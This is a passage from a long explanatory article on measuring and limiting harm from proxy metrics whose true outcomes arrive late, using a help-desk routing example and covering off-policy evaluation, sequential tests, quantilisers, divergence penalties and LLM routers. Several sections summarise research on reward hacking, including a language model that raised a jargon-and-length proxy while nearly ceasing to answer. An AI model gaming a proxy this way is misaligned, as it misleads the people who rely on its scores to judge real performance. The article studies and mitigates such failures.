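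The gap in success rate between the scorer's requests and the slice measures the effect of the routing, because both groups come from the same days and the same mix of faults. The desk should also track the slice's success rate over time. If both teams start closing tickets with temporary patches, the share of lasting repairs will fall in both groups and the gap may hardly change, but the slice's success rate will drop below its earlier 62.5%.

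A falling slice could also mean that failures have become more common for an outside reason, such as older machines. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* separates the two explanations by measuring how often the proxy was met within each outcome. In the trial records, 77% of lasting repairs and 59% of failed ones had closed the same day. If failures become more common but otherwise look as they did before, both figures should stay about the same. If technicians start patching, the figure for failed repairs will rise. In the paper's tests, a detector that used measures of this kind raised no extra false alarms when only the proportions of the outcomes changed, whereas detectors that tracked the overall error rate did.

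### How long the answer takes

The desk can calculate in advance how many slice cases it needs. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, counting gaps in either direction. The number is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)/19] / (p − q)²

Here p is the success rate in the slice and q is the success rate among requests the scorer routes. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the chosen error rate and power. The 19 appears because the scorer routes 19 requests for every one in the slice.

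If the scorer sends everything to Team A, q is 55% and p is 62.5%, so the desk needs about 345 slice cases. It collects them in seven days, and the last of them matures around day 67. Smaller gaps take much longer, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases:

| Gap | Slice cases needed | Answer with 1,000 requests a day | Answer with 10,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 points | 345 | day 67 | day 61 |
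| 2 points | 4,840 | day 157 | day 70 |
| 1 point | 19,350 | day 447 | day 99 |

Ten times the traffic gives a result for a 2-point gap almost three months sooner, but no amount of traffic gives any result before day 60. Lee and colleagues advise using extra traffic to look for smaller effects.

A 2-point gap takes 97 days of requests to detect, and a desk that retrains weekly will have used about 14 versions of the scorer in that time. The measured gap is then an average across those versions, which may hide the difference between a good early version and a bad late one. In the nine-week example, the gap after three retrainings was only 2.25 points, so a single week's requests would probably not have been enough to detect it.

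The slice does little harm compared with the harm it can reveal. If the scorer correctly sends everything to Team B, the desk loses fewer than four lasting repairs a day to the coin tosses. If the scorer sends everything to Team A, the desk loses about 71 a day compared with an even split, or nearly 4,800 by day 67.

The option-level check is ready at about the same time. Detecting the 15-point difference between the teams takes about 160 matured cases per team, and the slice provides 175 per team in a week. A desk with ten teams would get only 35 per team in a week.

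### Judging a routing rule before using it

Once the slice has run for a few months, the desk can also use its matured cases to judge a new scorer before launch. Off-policy evaluation uses records of choices made under one policy, or rule for choosing options, to estimate how well a different policy would have performed.

Suppose a new scorer would send easy requests to Team A and hard ones to Team B. Four weeks of the slice contain 1,400 matured requests. In about 700 of them, the coin toss picked the same team the new scorer would have. If 455 of those 700 stayed fixed, the new scorer's estimated success rate is 65%, plus or minus about 3.5 points. This is the simplest form of inverse-propensity weighting, in which each matching case counts twice because it had a 50% chance of going to that team.

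When the recorded option was picked at random from K equally likely ones, it matches a given rule's choice in only about one case in K. A company with five notifications can therefore use about a fifth of its random records to judge any one rule, and a shop with 80 products can use a much smaller share. Lee and colleagues warn that with so few usable records, a small improvement may be impossible to detect, whichever early signal the developer chooses.

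The *direct method* avoids this waste by averaging a model's predictions for the options that the new rule would choose. Its estimates are steadier but can be wrong, and *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) notes that the size of the error is hard to measure from the data.

Saito and colleagues released records from seven days in 2019 when the fashion site ZOZOTOWN ran two recommendation policies side by side, one random and one that learned from clicks. A researcher can use the random policy's records to estimate the other policy's click rate, then compare the estimate with the actual rate.

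Lee and colleagues used a sample of these records for the comparison described earlier, in which the direct method's 95% interval excluded the true click rate. That interval was about 20 times narrower than those from weighting methods. The direct method's interval reflects how much the model's predictions vary from record to record, so it can be very narrow around a wrong value. Lee and colleagues call this problem the interval trap. More data may not help, since in simulations with 500 to 50,000 records, the direct method's error stayed at about 0.10 while its interval was about 0.017 wide. On the forest-cover data, its interval ran from 67.9% to 68.8%, and the true value was 72.9%.

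A better model could reduce these errors, so the results are stronger evidence against trusting narrow intervals than against the direct method. Lee and colleagues mainly use doubly robust estimates instead.

Developers can also miscalculate the uncertainty interval. They often estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeating a calculation on many random resamples of the data. The middle 95% of the resampled results is a reasonable interval. An interval for the average of those results measures something different, and it shrinks as the computer draws more resamples. Lee and colleagues found that a carelessly computed interval could make every candidate signal look like a significant improvement. With correct intervals on Thumbtack's records, none of the candidates beat the policy already in use.

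Off-policy evaluation shortens the wait by using old cases, so it assumes that the teams still work as they did when those cases came in. It can't predict how they will respond to the new scorer, so the desk still has to compare the scorer with the slice after launch.

### Rolling correlation and the regret gap

A desk that keeps collecting matured outcomes can also track how closely the proxy and the outcome move together. *Better Call Reward* uses two measures. The first is the rolling correlation between proxy reward and true reward over a recent window, set at 128 in the study. It should be close to 1 if the proxy tracks true reward well, and near zero if it no longer does.

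The second measure, the regret gap, compares how far each has moved since the start:

regret gap = (P_t − P_0) − α(R_t − R_0)

P is the smoothed proxy reward, R is the smoothed true reward, and α converts true reward into units of proxy reward. The study assumed that P and R still moved together during the first 10% of training, so it fitted α on that period as their covariance divided by the variance of R. A growing gap means that the proxy reward is rising by more than the true reward accounts for.

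The study trained a language model to answer yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. Over the run, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed flat. The regret gap reached values near 2 before ending at 1.097, and the rolling correlation ended at −0.020.

The average true reward stayed nearly flat even though the model almost stopped giving answers. A right answer scored +1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. On 320 test questions, the model went from 50% right and 40% wrong to about 7% right and 4% wrong, so its average true reward fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03. The loss of answers may be partly mechanical, because the longer responses ran into a length limit that could cut off the answer at the end. The study used one model and one training run, so its exact values are not thresholds for other systems.

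Neither measure would work at the help desk without changes. The correlation compares individual cases, so it misses the surrogate paradox. In the trial records, the correlation between same-day closure and lasting repair was 0.19. If the desk sent everything to Team A, the correlation would rise to 0.20, but the rate of lasting repairs would fall by 7.5 percentage points.

The regret gap can fail because of its calibration. In the nine-week example, each retraining raised same-day closures by 1 point and lowered lasting repairs by 0.75 points. Fitting α to those weeks gives −1.33, and the gap then stays at zero because the fitted α makes the harmful relation the baseline. Both quantities are percentages, so the desk could instead set α to 1, which would give a gap of 17.5 points once Team A had every request.

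The legal study could score each answer as soon as the model wrote it, but the help desk must wait 60 days for the outcome that corresponds to today's proxy value. Both measures therefore always describe decisions from two months ago. If the desk calibrated α on the first 10% of a year, it could not finish until about day 96.

The desk has to pair each outcome with the proxy value from the same request, so the newest point on the chart is 60 days old. Comparing today's proxy with the outcomes that arrive today mixes requests made 60 days apart. On day 63 of the example, same-day closures were up 9 points and the newest outcomes were unchanged, so this comparison gives a gap of 9 points (with α at 1). The true gap for the decisions made that day was 15.75 points. A healthy scorer that had raised closures and lasting repairs equally would also have shown a gap of 9 points on day 63, because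 the outcomes would not yet have caught up.

### Combining a few outcomes with many predictions

On any date t after day 60, the share of the desk's requests that have matured is (t − 60)/t. On day 67 that is about 10%. The other 90% have early signals but no outcomes, and prediction-powered inference is a way to use them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average in two parts:

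estimate = average prediction for pending cases + average of (outcome − prediction) for matured cases

Suppose the scorer has been sending all its requests to Team A, and the desk predicts lasting repairs from same-day closure. For the matured requests, the predictions averaged 64.5%, but only 55% stayed fixed, so the correction is −9.5 points. If the predictions for the pending requests average 65%, the corrected estimate is 55.5%. A surrogate index would have given 65%. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2025) works out the formal connection between the two approaches, treating a model's prediction as one more early signal.

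The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the prediction errors / n + variance of the predictions / N)

where n is the number of matured cases and N the number of pending ones. When N is large, the margin depends mostly on how accurate the predictions are.

The time this saves depends on R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of true outcomes needed falls by a fraction of about R², so an R² of 0.5 halves it. This holds only if pending cases greatly outnumber matured ones. In general, the variance is multiplied by 1 − R² × N/(n + N), where n is the number of matured cases and N is the number of pending ones.

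The help desk would save little time. Same-day closure has an R² of about 0.04, which would bring the answer for a 2-point gap forward from day 157 to about day 156. Repeat contact by the employee within a week has an R² of about 0.29 and would bring the answer forward to about day 146. The slice never has more than 3,000 pending cases, so pending cases can't outnumber matured ones for long.

Weak predictions can even make an estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a weight that reduces the influence of poor predictions, and claimed that the resulting intervals always improve on those from true outcomes alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this guarantee holds only in large samples, because the weight has to be estimated from the same scarce outcomes. For normally distributed data with n true outcomes, predictions help only if their correlation with the outcome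 exceeds 1/√(n − 2). By this threshold, same-day closure would start to help after about 30 matured cases.

Matured cases are always the oldest ones, which is a more serious difficulty for the desk. The method assumes that matured and pending cases come from the same distribution. If technicians began using temporary patches in week four, a correction learned from week one would be too small, and the estimate would miss the proxy drift it was meant to detect. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the method failed in simulated experiments where the effect changed during enrolment. The method also performed poorly with rare outcomes. In one sample of 30,000 advertising users, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85.0% of the time.

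The surrogate index did much worse in some of Chen's tests. On data from an email campaign sent to 64,000 customers, its estimate was off by 24.9%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 7.2% of the time. A test for disagreement between the two methods gave a positive result in only 11% of trials, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the early signal is sound. Chen recommends the prediction-powered estimate when outcomes are missing at random and each group has enough observed outcomes, with a single review date fixed in advance.

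### Looking more than once

Few managers will wait until day 157 to look at the results. But each look at an ordinary test gives noise another chance to cross the threshold, so someone who looks daily and stops at the first significant result will have a false-alarm rate far above 5%. In *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) simulated 10,000 comparisons between identical options. With constant checking, the false-alarm rate of an ordinary test climbed towards 100% as the data accumulated.

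Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) brought them to online experiments with p-values that remain valid however often someone checks. Maharaj and colleagues use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary interval extends 1.96/√n standard deviations either way. Theirs extends

√[ 2(nρ² + 1)/(n²ρ²) × ln(√(nρ² + 1)/0.05) ]

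where ρ is a setting that determines the sample size at which the interval is most efficient. Even there, it is about 55% wider than the ordinary one.

Among 2,089 real experiments on Adobe's platform, 901 were significant by an ordinary test with repeated looks, but only 593 of these were also significant by the confidence sequence. The other 308 aren't necessarily false alarms, because nobody knows the true effects and the confidence sequence is slower to detect real ones. It needs two to three times as many cases to reach the same power as an ordinary test. The help desk would then have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.5-point gap by somewhere between about day 74 and day 81, and a 2-point gap by somewhere between about day 254 and day 350. It would detect larger gaps sooner, and with luck could detect these sooner too.

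If the desk can set its review dates beforehand, a group sequential test needs less data. It divides the permitted 5% risk of false alarms among the planned reviews. In Maharaj and colleagues' simulations, it had the highest power of the methods that kept false alarms under control, but the desk can't extend the test if the result is unclear.

Delayed outcomes need extra care because a treatment can affect when an outcome arrives as well as what it is. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, simulate a treatment that brings in revenue sooner but less of it, so it leads at first and loses later. Standard sequential methods assume that outcomes arrive in a fixed order, but here the order depends on the treatment.

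They solve this by estimating, at each look, only the revenue that would have arrived by then if everyone had received a given option. They build a separate confidence sequence for each option and combine the two. Across 200 simulated assignments, the combined sequence contained the true difference at every moment in 99.0% of runs, above the intended 95%. On a live software release, the method detected an increase in memory crashes almost immediately.

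The help desk could use this method to count each team's failures so far in the slice, and raise an alarm long before day 60 if one team's repairs were failing quickly. Having fewer early failures would not show that a team's repairs last longer, since Team A's may fail early and Team B's late. To compare how long the repairs last, the desk can apply a standard sequential test to requests that have all waited the full 60 days. Their outcomes then become available in the order the requests arrived, whichever team handled them.

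*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) combines sequential testing with predictions. An e-value is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and rejecting the hypothesis only when the e-value reaches 20 keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, no matter how often someone checks it. In an experiment that gradually corrupted the true labels, the combined method detected the change much sooner than a test that used only the same few labels. A version that treated predictions as outcomes rejected the hypothesis with very high confidence before it had become false.

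## Limiting the damage from an imperfect score

Once the help desk has confirmed that using its scorer leads to fewer lasting repairs, it can follow the score less closely, make the score more conservative or tie it more closely to the outcome. Following the score less closely works best when high scores are right on average but a few are badly wrong. If the score ranks the two teams in the wrong order, following it less closely reduces the harm but is still no better than ignoring it.

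### Stopping early

A developer training a language model can pause periodically to collect fresh human ratings, and stop training when the ratings start to fall. This is simple but expensive, as Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues note in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). It is also slow when the outcome takes 60 days to appear, because the developer sees the fall two months after it began.

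*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that does not require observing a fall in the true reward. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies together form a solid with flat sides, and a reward is a direction in this space. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, moving straight in the proxy's direction raises both. Once the policy reaches a side of the solid, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along that side, which may lower the true reward.

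For example, let x and y measure changes from the starting policy, with 4x + 3y never above 20. The proxy is x and the true reward is 0.6x + 0.8y. The optimiser first raises x to 5, which lifts the true reward from 0 to 3. At that point 4x + 3y equals 20, so the optimiser has to lower y to raise x any further. When x reaches 8, y is −4 and the true reward has fallen to 1.6.

With the proxy scaled to length 1, the rule stops optimisation when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ, where θ is the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Here θ is about 53° and sin θ is 0.8. The proxy gains 1 per unit on the first stretch and 0.6 along the boundary, so optimisation stops at x = 5, where the true reward peaks.

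This caution can mean missing a higher true reward. If the true reward were 0.6x − 0.8y, it would be at the same angle to the proxy, but continuing to x = 8 would raise it from 3 to 8. The rule stops at x = 5 in both cases because the developer doesn't know which reward is the true one.

In 19.3% of 30,400 simulated runs in small artificial environments, the true reward rose and then fell. Given the correct angle, the rule prevented every fall but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the developer assumes too small an angle, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Early stopping therefore suits cases where a fall would be much worse than a missed gain. It doesn't work for the help desk, which has no peak to stop at.

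### Choosing at random near the top

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another form of restraint called a quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of choices, such as those experienced staff would make, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. No choice becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times as large, or ten times for the top 10%.

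In the earlier example, one answer in 1,000 always got the top score but was worth −3, and the rest had normal errors. A quantiliser would give these results:

| Picks at random from | Chance of an overrated answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 1.20 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 1.42 |
| Top 0.2% | 50% | −0.31 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | −3.00 |

The best fraction depends on how common the overrated answers are, which the developer usually doesn't know. The bound also gives little protection if the trusted distribution already includes harmful choices, and it weakens over a series of decisions. With q = 0.1, two decisions in a row can make a harmful pair 100 times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

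Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit to how much the proxy can underrate a choice. He tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards, including a hopping robot that earned reward for leaning forward. On all three tasks, the quantilisers beat agents that maximised the proxy. On the hopping task, a quantiliser using the top 1% also clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, even though one of those was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee.

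*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies soft best-of-n, which makes higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen without always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this method on models that control robots, with 75 candidates per decision. The benefit was modest, and no single setting was best on both measures under every type of scoring error.

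With two teams and an even split as the trusted policy, a quantiliser assigns each request at random, with odds weighted towards the higher-scoring team. At q = 0.8, it sends 62.5% of requests to Team A, and 60.6% of all repairs last, compared with 55% when always following the score and 62.5% when ignoring it and splitting requests evenly.

### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

Instead of limiting the choice directly, a developer can subtract a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from a trusted one, called the base policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work out how large the penalty should be. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. If r is positive and the new policy does only things the base policy sometimes does, then

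true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of P/Q − 1 over the new policy's choices, where P is a choice's new probability and Q its old one. For a policy that picks from the top fraction q, it equals 1/q − 1. With normally distributed proxy scores and r = 0.9, the guarantee is:

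| Picks at random from | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 4 | 0.59 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 99 | −1.86 |

These are worst cases. If the errors were normal and independent of the true reward, picking from the top 1% would gain about 2.4.

Developers of language models usually penalise KL divergence, which averages log(P/Q) instead. Each use of an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely adds 6.9 to the KL penalty but 999 to χ². The difference is largest for very rare answers. If a model starts giving a one-in-a-billion answer 1% of the time, the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats, but χ² is about 100,000. A chi-squared penalty therefore blocks the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found for heavy-tailed errors.

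In the experiments, the chi-squared penalty did only slightly better than the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model and treated a larger reward model's scores as the truth. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. Training with a KL penalty gave 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs.

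Whether the penalty covered the situations a policy leads to, as well as its individual actions, mattered more than whether it used KL or chi-squared divergence. In a simulation of insulin dosing, slightly smaller doses can add up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalties on actions alone left the true reward just below the base policy's −72,600, at −73,400 for KL and −74,800 for chi-squared. Penalties that also covered the resulting situations raised it to −48,900 and −47,600. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer waiting for delayed outcomes couldn't identify quickly.

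The theory suggests a penalty strength equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). For the help desk, r is 0.19 across individual requests, so the strength is about 0.45. Sending everything to Team A raises same-day closures by 10 percentage points but incurs a penalty of 45, so the desk would keep its even split. The penalty prevents the harm only by making the score useless, and it would also stop the desk from following a correct score with the same weak correlation.

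### Shrinkage and lower confidence bounds

Shrinking scores towards the average can change a choice when some scores rest on much less evidence than others. Suppose Team A has repaired a rare fault 10 times and 9 of the repairs lasted, while Team B has repaired it 100 times and 75 lasted. Past variation between faults might justify weighting the desk's average success rate of 62.5% as 30 extra cases for each team. Team A's estimate then falls from 90% to 69.4% and Team B's from 75% to 72.1%, so Team B gets the request. The drawback is that the desk underrates an exceptional team until more of that team's repairs are on record.

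A lower confidence bound goes further by subtracting a multiple of each estimate's uncertainty. Subtracting one standard deviation here leaves 62.2% for Team A and 68.2% for Team B. In *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, Jeunen and Goethals (2022) use this approach for scorers trained on an earlier system's choices, which leave some options with little data. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that the multiple needs tuning and the best value isn't always obvious.

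Caution can also prevent learning. If the desk never sends this fault to Team A, it will never have more than 10 records of Team A's work on it. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) finds lower bounds suitable for short deployments, but a long-running system has more to gain from trying uncertain options. A random slice lets the desk try some uncertain options while keeping the scorer cautious.

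Neither method corrects a bad label. The desk has thousands of records showing that Team A closes 80% of requests the same day and Team B closes 60%, so either method barely changes the two estimates.

### When ensemble members share an error

An ensemble averages several scorers, or takes a more cautious summary such as the average minus the standard deviation. If each of m members has error variance e, and the correlation between any two members' errors is c, the average has error variance

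e × [c + (1 − c)/m]

Five members with independent errors cut the variance by 80%. If the correlation is 0.8, they cut it by only 16%.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of five reward models. Some ensembles varied only the random seed for the final training on human preferences, while others also varied the seed for the much longer pretraining on general text. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model rated summaries selected using a single scorer above the original language model's in 85.3% of cases. This rose to 87.3% for ensembles that varied only the final training seed and 90% for those that also varied the pretraining seed. Varying the pretraining seed takes much more compute, because each member must be pretrained separately.

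Members of the ensembles still shared errors. In one set of training data, about 8% of the answers were lists, but after a language model was trained against an ensemble, about half of its answers were lists. On another task, summaries doubled in length. All the members had learned from the same preferences, and they extrapolated in the same way to answers unlike any in the data. Subtracting the standard deviation of their scores doesn't help in such cases, because members that make the same mistake give similar scores.

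Coste and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that cautious ensembles with a small KL penalty prevented over-optimisation without reducing performance. Eisenstein and colleagues' less favourable result is probably the better guide to practice, because they used human preference labels and Coste and colleagues used synthetic ones.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) targets overrated answers directly by training the reward model to predict the human preferences in the data while giving low scores to the answers that a language model selects using that reward model.

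### Tying the score to matured outcomes

All these methods treat the labels as correct, but the labels may not match what people really want, and correcting that mismatch requires outcome data. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch is a separate source of over-optimisation, which their experiments did not capture.

As cases mature, the desk can refit the link between early signals and lasting repairs. If same-day closure is the only input, refitting on the trial records gives the same surrogate index as before, which wrongly puts Team A ahead. If the team is also an input, a quick closure by Team A counts for less than one by Team B, and the predicted success rates are correct. A new team would have no matured records, so the desk would have to rely on signals alone for that team's first 60 days.

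If the desk keeps the random slice permanently, it will always have recent records of both teams for this refitting. The desk can also use the slice to decide when to return to an earlier policy. Laidlaw and colleagues count a proxy as failing when optimising it gives a worse true reward than the base policy, and the desk can use the same threshold.

The desk can easily go back to the old policy if it has kept it ready to run, and it doesn't have to wait for final proof. If the scorer sends everything to Team A, reverting to an even split on day 14, when repeat contacts first show a problem, limits the loss to about 1,000 lasting repairs, compared with nearly 4,800 if the desk waits until day 67. If the alarm turns out to be false, the desk loses a few weeks of the scorer's benefits.

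The previous version is often the wrong one to restore. After nine retrainings on same-day closure, going back one version would raise the rate of lasting repairs only from 55.75% to 56.5%. The desk should return to the last policy whose matured outcomes were good.

### Several signals, each with a limit

A weighted sum of proxies is still a proxy, and an optimiser can raise it by improving one signal at the expense of another. Suppose the desk gives equal weight to same-day closure and to the share of employees who don't return within a week. Team A scores 80% and 82%, and Team B scores 60% and 88%. The averages are 81% and 74%, so Team A still ranks higher. Team B ranks higher only if the second signal gets more than 77% of the weight, and the desk can't tell whether that weighting is right without outcome data. No choice of weights can correct for something that every signal omits.

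The desk could instead maximise same-day closures while allowing at most 14% of employees to return within a week. Under that limit, Team A could handle only a third of requests, and 65% of repairs would last. Repeat contacts would no longer be a reliable warning sign, so the desk would need another.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained a small dialogue model with limits on two rewards, one for matching the wording of a reference reply and one for matching its intent. An independent quality score rose and then fell as either reward increased. They set each reward's target near the value where the quality score peaked, and adjusted the weights during training so that a reward lost influence once it reached its target. The best methods kept the model as close as possible to its original form while meeting both targets.

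Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. Because the two rewards were correlated, targets found jointly worked better than targets found separately. Finding the targets took ten training runs and repeated access to the quality score, which was an average of automatic measures, not a human judgement. With a 60-day outcome, the same search could take years if the desk ran the trials one after another.

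### Netflix's training weights

Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, describe a recommender at Netflix that uses estimates of long-term satisfaction without optimising them directly. The system is a language model that reads a member's viewing history and ranks the catalogue. Separate reward models estimate how strongly each past engagement, such as a long play, is associated with later results such as returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. Other rewards balance types of content. The combined estimate becomes a weight w on that training example:

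loss = −Σ w × log(predicted probability of the title the member chose)

Suppose members with a certain history choose a familiar series 80% of the time and a documentary 20%, and the series has a weight of 1 and the documentary a weight of 2. A model that fits these weighted data perfectly will give the series a probability of 67% and the documentary 33%. A system that maximised the weight would always recommend the documentary. Weighting can multiply a title's probability by at most the largest weight divided by the average weight, much as a quantiliser limits the factor to 1/q. But if the reward models overrate a kind of engagement, the recommender will still learn to favour it.

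Netflix gives simplicity, stability and cost as its reasons, not protection from over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning brought further gains in preliminary experiments, but Li and colleagues left it for future work because training was expensive. In a four-week test on about 10% of traffic, GenRec raised Netflix's core metric by 0.006% over the existing system, a small but statistically significant gain. But GenRec also differed from that system in its model, inputs and training data, and no reported test isolates the effect of the weights.

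### Matching the remedy to the cause

The desk should start with the option-level check, because a wrong ranking rules out every remedy that only weakens optimisation.

| What the desk finds | What to do | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The team with more same-day closures has fewer lasting repairs | Return to the last policy with good matured outcomes, then change the label | The new label may fail in another way |
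| All scores are equally noisy | Shrink the forecasts and collect more data | Shrinking alone leaves the choices unchanged |
| Some options have few records | Use shrinkage or a lower confidence bound, and keep a random slice | The desk adopts real improvements slowly |
| A few unfamiliar cases get very high scores | Compare fewer candidates, quantilise or add a chi-squared penalty | The base policy may itself be poor |
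| The outcome rises and then falls as optimisation increases | Stop near the measured peak, or set a limit on each signal | The peak may move after retraining |
| The scorer relies on a superficial feature | Retrain on matched pairs in which only that feature differs | The scorer may rely on features nobody tested |
| Quick closure no longer predicts lasting repair as well as it did | Refit on the newest matured cases | The refitted link is at least 60 days old |
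| Teams have learned to raise the signal | Add a signal that is harder to alter, and keep another out of training and bonuses | Teams may learn to alter the new signal |
| New kinds of request are arriving | Send more of them to the random slice and retrain as they mature | Scores for these requests stay unreliable for at least 60 days |
| The cause is still unclear | Fall back while investigating | The desk loses any benefit the scorer had |

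## Routing queries between language models

A company with access to several language models can use a router to choose which one answers each query. A small model may answer for a fraction of a cent, while a large one may cost many times as much and take longer but answers more questions correctly. The router has to choose before any model has answered. Routing has become a sizeable business. OpenRouter, a platform that offers about 400 models, had 8 million users in May 2026, and the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy it for more than $8 billion, according to Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026).

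### The usual rule and its labels

Many routers compute a score for each model and choose the highest:

score = predicted quality − λ × predicted cost

Predicted quality is usually the probability of a correct answer, and λ is how much quality the company will give up to save one unit of cost. Suppose a cheap model has a 70% chance of answering a query correctly and costs $1 per 1,000 queries, while a strong model has a 90% chance and costs $21. If λ is 0.5 percentage points per dollar, the scores are 69.5 and 79.5, and the router picks the strong model. If λ is 2 percentage points per dollar, the scores are 68 and 48, and it picks the cheap one.

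Routers learn to predict quality from four main kinds of label:

| Label | Where it comes from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Test questions with known answers | Requests that have no single right answer |
| AI judge | A language model that grades each answer | Mistakes in confident, well-written answers |
| Preference | People who compare two answers | Mistakes that the reader doesn't notice |
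| Live behaviour | Users who switch models or keep using one | Problems that appear after the conversation ends |

AI judges can distort the comparison between models in either direction, as Garg and Sagtani found for general knowledge and medicine.

Most published tests grade routers by immediate labels, usually answer keys, so there is little evidence on delayed outcomes. If the help desk used two language models to write repair instructions, it might learn from such tests which model makes fewer mistakes, but not which model's repairs still held after 60 days.

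### Commercial routers and random choice

In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 English queries. The queries came from 17 benchmarks in areas including coding, mathematics, office work and general knowledge. For each query, they recorded the router's choice, then ran the chosen model themselves to measure every cost and grade in the same way.

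They compared each router with a random choice between two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the much more expensive Claude Opus 5. The random choice ignored the query, and its odds were set so that its average cost matched the router's. None of the 14 settings beat it:

| Router | Settings | Accuracy compared with random choice (points) | Link with difficulty | Link with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
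| OpenRouter | 6 | −2.0 to −8.8 | −0.16 to +0.08 | 0.49 to 0.60 |
| Microsoft Azure | 2 | −2.2 to −8.4 | +0.10 to +0.18 | 0.36 to 0.37 |
| Not Diamond | 2 | −4.1 to −8.8 | −0.12 to +0.07 | 0.60 to 0.68 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | 1 | −1.0 | +0.15 | 0.79 |
| Nadir | 2 | −1.4 to −1.8 | +0.12 | 0.39 to 0.45 |
| OrcaRouter | 1 | −10.5 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

Azure's balanced setting answered 72.8% of queries correctly at $15.69 per 1,000, while choosing models at random got about 81% right for the same cost. Only the vLLM router's gap from random choice was within the margin of error, and it had an advantage because Wang and colleagues had fitted it to their own training data.

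Wang and colleagues defined a query's difficulty as the share of 26 models that failed it. The link between difficulty and the router's choice is +1 if the harder query in every pair went to the more capable model, −1 if it always went to the less capable one, and about zero if difficulty made no difference. The link with source is close to zero if the benchmark a query came from doesn't help predict the router's choice, and 1 if it fully determines that choice. For most of the routers, the choice depended much more on the kind of query than on its difficulty.

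In five settings, the router tended to send queries with longer answers to cheaper models, even though these queries tended to be harder.

The random choice was hard to beat because Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 1.6 points below Opus 5 and cost 96% less. Some of the routers did not yet offer Gemini 3.7 Flash. When Wang and colleagues compared those routers with a random choice between two older GPT models, five of the 14 settings were indistinguishable from random choice and the other nine were still worse. Newer models therefore explain only part of the shortfall.

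Wang and colleagues work at Fastino Labs, which sells a competing router called Pioneer. The company benefits from evidence that its rivals perform badly, and the study did not test Pioneer. But the study's main conclusion, that a well-chosen pair of models leaves little for any router to improve, weakens the case for Pioneer too. The academic benchmark RouterBench also found in 2024 that none of the learned routers it tested beat a random mixture of good models.

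### What the usual objective rewards

Wang and colleagues argue that routers have little reason to respond to difficulty, because the usual objective doesn't reward it. They use the Rasch model, a formula from exam research, for the chance that a model answers correctly:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

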